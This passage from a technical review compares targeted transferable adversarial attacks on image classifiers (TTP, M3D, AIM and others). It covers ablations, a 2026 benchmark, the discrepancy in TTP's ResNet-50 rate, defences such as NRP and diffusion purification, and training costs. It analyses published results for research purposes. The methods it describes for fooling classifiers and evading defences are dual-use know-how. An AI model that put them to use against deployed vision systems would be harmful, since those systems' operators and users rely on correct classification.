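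M3D's lead over TTP is more believable than the rates, because the same criterion applies to both methods. The smallest gap is 19 points, and random sampling of 100 images usually shifts each rate by no more than about five points. So M3D seems to transfer better to a model with different training data and labels, but the test doesn't show how often the service would classify an altered picture outright as the target.

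### Cross-entropy in a newer recipe

M3D's ablation is the closest available check on Naseer and colleagues' explanation of why TTP works. Zhao and colleagues trained three kinds of generator, all with ResNet50 surrogates:

| Unseen model | One fixed surrogate | Two trainable surrogates, no discrepancy loss | Full M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 71.26% | 76.86% | 92.41% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.73% | 85.07% | 94.39% |
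| ResNet152 | 78.36% | 79.51% | 93.85% |
| WideResNet | 78.88% | 80.19% | 93.87% |
| Average of the four | 77.6% | 80.4% | 93.6% |
| ResNet50 trained on stylised images | 24.18% | 31.48% | 65.36% |

The discrepancy loss accounts for 13 of the 16 points that full M3D gains on the four ordinary networks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the other three to having two surrogates, but the second version also trains the surrogates, so those three points could come from either change.

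The first column matters most for TTP. Its generator uses one frozen surrogate and learns by cross-entropy, like GAP, and it never sees a target image. The next table places its results between the published GAP and TTP figures, and the last column shows how much of the difference between GAP and TTP the generator makes up.

| Unseen model | GAP | M3D's control | TTP | Share of TTP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
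| VGG19 | 58.47% | 71.26% | 78.15% | 65% |
| DenseNet121 | 71.72% | 81.73% | 81.64% | 101% |
| ResNet152 | 64.89% | 78.36% | 80.56% | 86% |
| WideResNet | 61.82% | 78.88% | 78.25% | 104% |
| Average | 64.2% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 86% |

On average, then, a generator can get 86% of TTP's gain over GAP without matching anything. But the three generators differ in more than their losses. The following comparison assumes that Naseer and colleagues ran GAP as its creators published it:

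| | GAP | M3D's control | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Logarithm of cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Two-way KL plus the similarity term |
| Keeping to the budget | Scaling | Clipping | Clipping |
| Smoothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transformed copies of source images | No | Probably | Yes |
| Epochs | 20 | Probably 10 | 20 |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Who trained it | Naseer and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Naseer and colleagues |

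The entries marked "probably" come from the description of full M3D. The supplement states that M3D uses TTP's transformations, and the code page lists 10 training epochs, but neither specifies whether the control used the same settings. The batch size may also differ, since M3D's example command uses 16 images on each of three graphics cards, while TTP uses batches of 20.

The control and GAP have nearly the same loss but very different recipes, so most of the 13-point gap between them must come from the recipe. The control's recipe is similar to TTP's but its loss is different, so the two-point gap between them is a rough estimate of how much the matching losses add. If the control was trained without transformed copies or for half as long, its result is more impressive.

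The two-point difference is also small, and it comes from single training runs by separate groups. Neither group repeated its runs from different random starts, so the real contribution of matching could be zero or several points more.

### The case for distribution matching

The strongest evidence for matching is still Naseer and colleagues' ablation, in which a generator trained with the matching loss alone, without smoothing or transformed copies, had more than twice the success rate of GAP and CDA. The same group ran all three methods, so differences in training recipe are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison with M3D's control.

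The control also falls short of TTP where transfer is hardest, by about seven points on VGG19 and six on the stylised ResNet50. VGG19 is the only one of the four ordinary networks without skip connections or anything similar, and on the other three the control is at most about two points behind. Matching may therefore help most when the unseen model is very different from the surrogate. This would fit the earlier conjecture that the target's boundary varies more between models than the set of classes that resemble it.

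Nobody has published such a control for the cases where TTP's lead was largest, with VGG19 as the surrogate or with 100 target classes. Tests by the groups behind TTAA and pattern injection partly fill this gap, since they also ran the older generators or took results for them from elsewhere. The table averages over six unseen networks in each row:

| Test by | Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
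| Wang and colleagues | VGG19 | 30.8% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet50 | 49.0% | 53.6% | 67.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | DenseNet121 | 42.3% | 44.6% | 60.4% |
| Feng and colleagues | VGG16 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 22.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | ResNet152 | 35.1% | 40.7% | 60.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 36.2% | 45.1% | 31.1% |

TTP beats the published versions of GAP and CDA with five of the six surrogates, so its lead over them doesn't depend on who does the testing. The two tests with VGG surrogates conflict, with TTP's rate triple CDA's in one and only five points higher in the other. With Inception-v3, TTP does worse than both GAP and CDA. But every CDA figure in that row falls on an exact tenth of a per cent, while the TTP figures don't, so the two sets may come from different experiments. GAP and CDA weren't given the newer recipe in any of these tests, so the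 results support TTP as a whole and not its loss function in particular.

Matching also works with MoCo, which is trained without class labels and so has no target-class score for cross-entropy to raise. The matching loss therefore lets an attacker use such models, even if it adds nothing when the attacker has a supervised ImageNet classifier.

In TTAA's ablation, adding a learned comparison of intermediate features improved on TTP's matching of class scores alone. This offers some support for matching the target distribution more broadly, since the target images may contain useful information that TTP misses. If so, TTP's weakness would be that it matches too little of that distribution.

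M3D doesn't rule this out, because its discrepancy loss would work just as well with a matching loss as with cross-entropy. Training M3D both ways would show whether target images still help once the surrogates change. For TTP, a cross-entropy generator trained with TTP's own code would be most informative with VGG19 as the surrogate, because Naseer and colleagues reported the largest relative gain there.

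## 2025 to 2026: retests on common benchmarks

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that ran TTP, M3D and AIM on the same 1,000 images and thirteen models. M3D had the highest average by a wide margin, TTP came second, and AIM, the newest of the three, came last. TTP reached its target for only 71.1% of images on ResNet-50, the surrogate in this benchmark, compared with 97.02% in 2021.

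### Thirteen models, one budget

The images come from a standard test set that uses ImageNet's classes, and the budget is the usual 16. Besides ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues tested three other convolutional networks, four transformer-type networks and five defences. One defence is adversarial training. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. HGD is a denoiser that learns to restore the features a classifier would compute from the clean image. NRP is the purifier from TTP's 2021 tests, and diffusion purification adds noise and lets an image-generating model remove it. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

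| Tested model | TTP | M3D | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 71.1 | 88.5 | 69.4 |
| VGG-16 | 71.8 | 89.2 | 51.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 52.4 | 79.8 | 43.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 59.0 | 15.7 |
| Visformer | 47.8 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
| Swin | 30.5 | 60.5 | 24.6 |
| PiT | 12.6 | 35.8 | 12.8 |
| ViT | 8.0 | 32.5 | 12.2 |
| HGD | 57.8 | 80.2 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
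| Randomised smoothing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| NRP | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Diffusion purification | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 29.9 | 46.8 | 23.2 |

The benchmark prints the untargeted success formula, which counts every altered image that doesn't receive its correct label. The targeted tables, including this one, must instead count the images that a model assigns to the target class. Under the untargeted formula, TTP's 0.2% rate would mean that the adversarially trained model labeled 99.8% of the altered images correctly, but even a basic iterative attack left that model wrong on 39.7% of images in the untargeted tests.

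Four of the thirteen rows are close to zero for every attack, which lowers the averages. On the seven unseen models without a defence, TTP averages 36.6%, M3D 61.9% and AIM 28.7%. M3D therefore still leads TTP when neither method's creators run the test. Its lead is between 23 and 30 points on each of these models except VGG-16, where TTP was already at 71.8%.

The benchmark's explanations fit its own table less well. Wang and colleagues note that TTP does better on models that resemble the surrogate, and they take this as support for its neighbourhood-similarity term. But M3D follows the same pattern without such a term, and it scores higher than TTP on every undefended model. Wang and colleagues also conclude that signals from labels alone or features alone are insufficient for targeted transfer, but M3D, which ranked first, uses no information about the target except its class number.

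### Vision transformers

Naseer and colleagues' 2021 tests of unseen architectures covered only convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which they left out, use attention, which computes new weights for each image to set how much each patch draws on the others. ViT is the basic version. PiT shrinks its grid of patches in stages, as convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. Swin does this too, and limits attention to small windows. Visformer uses convolutions instead of attention in its early layers.

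All three attacks did best on Visformer, followed by Swin, PiT and ViT. The ranking roughly follows how much each network borrows from convolutional designs, which is consistent with the 2021 finding that targeted perturbations transfer better between similar architectures. Whether a network is classed as a transformer predicts transfer less well, since TTP reached 47.8% on Visformer but only 32.8% on Inception-v3, which is convolutional throughout.

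Other generators have done much better than TTP's 8.0% on ViT. M3D reached 32.5% with the same surrogate architecture. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues tested three generators that each serve several target classes. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, these reached between 22.0% and 39.6% on a ViT, averaged over eight targets. The best was their own method, TGAF. Both TGAF and M3D learn by cross-entropy, so neither compares its outputs with those of target images.

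### The missing 26 points on ResNet-50

A drop from 97.02% to 71.1% is far too large to be chance. With 1,000 images, the random choice of pictures moves a rate near 70% by about three points at most. Other models offer a useful comparison, because the 2021 paper tested TTP's ResNet50 generators on an ordinary VGG16, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tested the released ones on Inception-v3:

| Tested model | Earlier rate | 2026 benchmark | Difference |
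|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 71.1% | −25.9 |
| VGG-16 | 78.8% | 71.8% | −7.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 39.8% | 32.8% | −7.0 |

One factor seems to have lowered TTP's rates by about seven points in general, and another seems to have lowered its rate on ResNet-50 by roughly nineteen more. In the benchmark, TTP does no better on ResNet-50, its supposed surrogate, than on VGG-16.

The most likely cause is that the benchmark and TTP used different ResNet-50 weights. Torchvision, PyTorch's library of pretrained image models, now offers a second set from a newer training recipe. Wang and colleagues say these weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend testing with them by setting `weights="DEFAULT"`. TTP's code dates from 2021 and loads the older weights. If the benchmark used TTP's released generators and followed its own advice, the ResNet-50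 row measures transfer to a network that those generators never trained against. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 have only one set of ImageNet weights in the library, so the change wouldn't affect them.

Results from earlier tests fit this explanation closely. AugMix training also uses strong augmentation. TTP reached 73.09% on an AugMix-trained ResNet50 in 2021, and M3D reached 90.09%. Their rates on the benchmark's ResNet-50 are similar, at 71.1% and 88.5%.

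This explanation remains an inference, because the benchmark's description of its settings doesn't identify the ResNet-50 weights or the origin of the generators, and refers readers to its code, TransferAttack, for the details of each attack. Wang and colleagues may have retrained TTP using the newer weights, in which case 71.1% would be a true white-box rate and TTP would have trouble fooling even its own surrogate. The high rate on VGG-16 makes this less likely, because a generator that performed so poorly against its surrogate in training would probably transfer worse. Anyone with the released generators could test the explanation by running the same altered images through both versions of ResNet-50. A rate near 97% on the older version would confirm it.

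The way the images were saved can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues recommend saving altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, since an attacker would usually have to. PNG rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which changes it by less than 1, compared with a perturbation budget of 16. JPG discards more information, but that would also lower the rate on VGG-16.

The target classes might explain part of the general seven-point drop. The test set assigns a target label to every image, but each TTP generator can target only one class, so following the assigned labels would require hundreds of generators. The benchmark more likely used a short fixed list, perhaps the ten classes for which Naseer and colleagues released trained generators. Harder classes would lower the rates, as they did in 2021, when TTP's rate fell five points after the number of targets rose from ten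 to 100. The benchmark also prepares images differently, shrinking them whole from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224, while TTP's code resizes each image to 256 and crops the centre.

If the ResNet-50 row does come from two sets of weights, it gives the transfer rate to a second undefended ResNet50, which the 2021 tests of defended models did not include. A drop from 97% to 71% between two networks with the same architecture would mean that differences in training alone can matter as much as moving from ResNet50 to VGG16.

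### NRP and the other defences

In 2021, NRP was the strongest filter up to a budget of 16 and quickly failed above it. TTP's 1.8% rate against NRP in the benchmark is consistent with NRP's strength at 16, but the benchmark didn't test larger budgets. The 2021 rates appear only in a plot, so they can't be compared precisely with the benchmark's. TTP's lead over GAP and CDA against NRP has little practical value at this budget because its own rate is under 2%.

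However, a low targeted success rate doesn't mean that the classifier labels images correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that NRP and diffusion purification can damage an image's real content while removing the perturbation. The classifier may then choose a class that is neither correct nor the attacker's target. The benchmark's untargeted tests show how often this could happen. A basic iterative attack left the classifier wrong on 42.3% of images with NRP and 8.7% with diffusion purification. For a stronger attack, the rates were 75.4% and 41.3%. NRP's near-complete protection against CDA in 2020 therefore doesn't extend to these attacks and classifiers.

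Newer generators are also somewhat more successful against the NRP defense. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TGAF had a targeted success rate of 3.5% to 13.6% across nine unseen networks defended by NRP. Diffusion purification kept the rate below 1% on all nine.

HGD gives almost no protection against TTP, which reached 57.8% on it, more than on six of the seven undefended unseen models. Liu and colleagues report 83.0% for TGAF on HGD with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. HGD did hold the basic iterative attack to 5.9% in the benchmark's untargeted tests. It may remove fine noise well but miss the larger patterns that generators produce.

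### AIM and the guiding image

TTP uses photographs of the target class only to compute its loss during training. AIM's generator takes such a photograph as a second input, and its semantic injection module feeds information from this guiding image into the generator while it processes the source image. Feng and colleagues' pattern injection is similar, but after training their generator uses stored averages instead of a photograph.

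Li and colleagues trained AIM for a single epoch and tested it on three target classes. With ResNet152 as the surrogate, AIM's overall success rate was 61.51%, compared with 42.61% for TTP. With DenseNet169 as the surrogate, AIM's success rate on vision transformers was 24.39%, compared with 5.90% for TTP.

The 2026 benchmark reverses this result. TTP beats AIM on every undefended model except ViT, where AIM leads by about four points, and PiT, where the two are nearly tied. On the four transformer-type networks, AIM averages 22.5%, close to the rate in its own paper, while TTP averages 24.7%. The benchmark and AIM's paper use different surrogates, and may use different transformers and target classes, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, AIM's advantage on transformers seems to depend on a setup in which TTP did unusually badly.

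The benchmark may also put AIM at a disadvantage. AIM's rate is 18 points higher on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, whereas TTP and M3D do equally well on both. This would make sense if Wang and colleagues had trained AIM with the newer ResNet-50 weights as its surrogate and used older generators for the other two. The table would then be comparing generators trained on different surrogates, and the newer ResNet-50 may be a poor one. The choice of guiding image could also matter. Two conflicting tests can't settle whether a guiding image helps. Training all three methods on the same surrogate, with the same targets and several random starts, would be a much better comparison.

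### One generator per class

Testing TTP on many targets is expensive because every class needs its own training run of 20 epochs over 50,000 source images. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Quantity | One class | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Generator updates | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Source images altered, without augmentation | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Source images altered, with one transformed copy of each | 2 million | 2 billion |
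| Target images through the surrogate | 1 million | 1 billion |

If one run took ten hours on a single graphics card, the whole set would take nearly 14 months. An attacker could avoid the computation in the last row by computing each target output once and storing it, because the surrogate is frozen and the target images never change. This would take at most 1.3 million passes for all the classes together. The computation in the other rows is harder to reduce without training for fewer epochs.

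Whether training a TTP generator is worth the computation depends on how many pictures share a target. Training one generator with transformed copies takes about two million forward and backward passes through the surrogate, as many as a 300-step iterative attack would use on 6,700 pictures. With more pictures than that, TTP takes less computation, not counting the computation within the generator itself. For 1,000 pictures with 1,000 different targets, the iterative attack needs 300,000 passes and TTP needs two billion.

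Researchers therefore built single networks that serve many classes. C-GSP, by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), takes the class label as an extra input. CGNC, by Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), replaces the label with a CLIP embedding of text describing the class, and *Dual-Flow* (2025) feeds a similar embedding into a diffusion model. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a generator for a single class transferred better than one for many classes, though improved iterative attacks matched or beat both. Most of these multi-class networks are also limited to the classes they trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues tested several of them on the 800 ImageNet classes left out of training. In transfer from VGG19 to ResNet50, C-GSP succeeded 0.08% of the time and CGNC 1.22%, while their own CD-MTA, which takes a target photograph instead of a label or text, succeeded 30.03% of the time.

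As a result, TTP has been dropping out of the newest comparisons. Liu and colleagues compare TGAF with C-GSP and CGNC, which also serve many classes, but leave out TTP. They also measured how closely the surrogate-style features of each generator's perturbations matched the average features of real target images. TGAF had the closest match and also transferred best, so a generator can apparently move toward the target class's features without a loss designed to match them. No retest of TTP seems to have appeared since the February 2026 benchmark.
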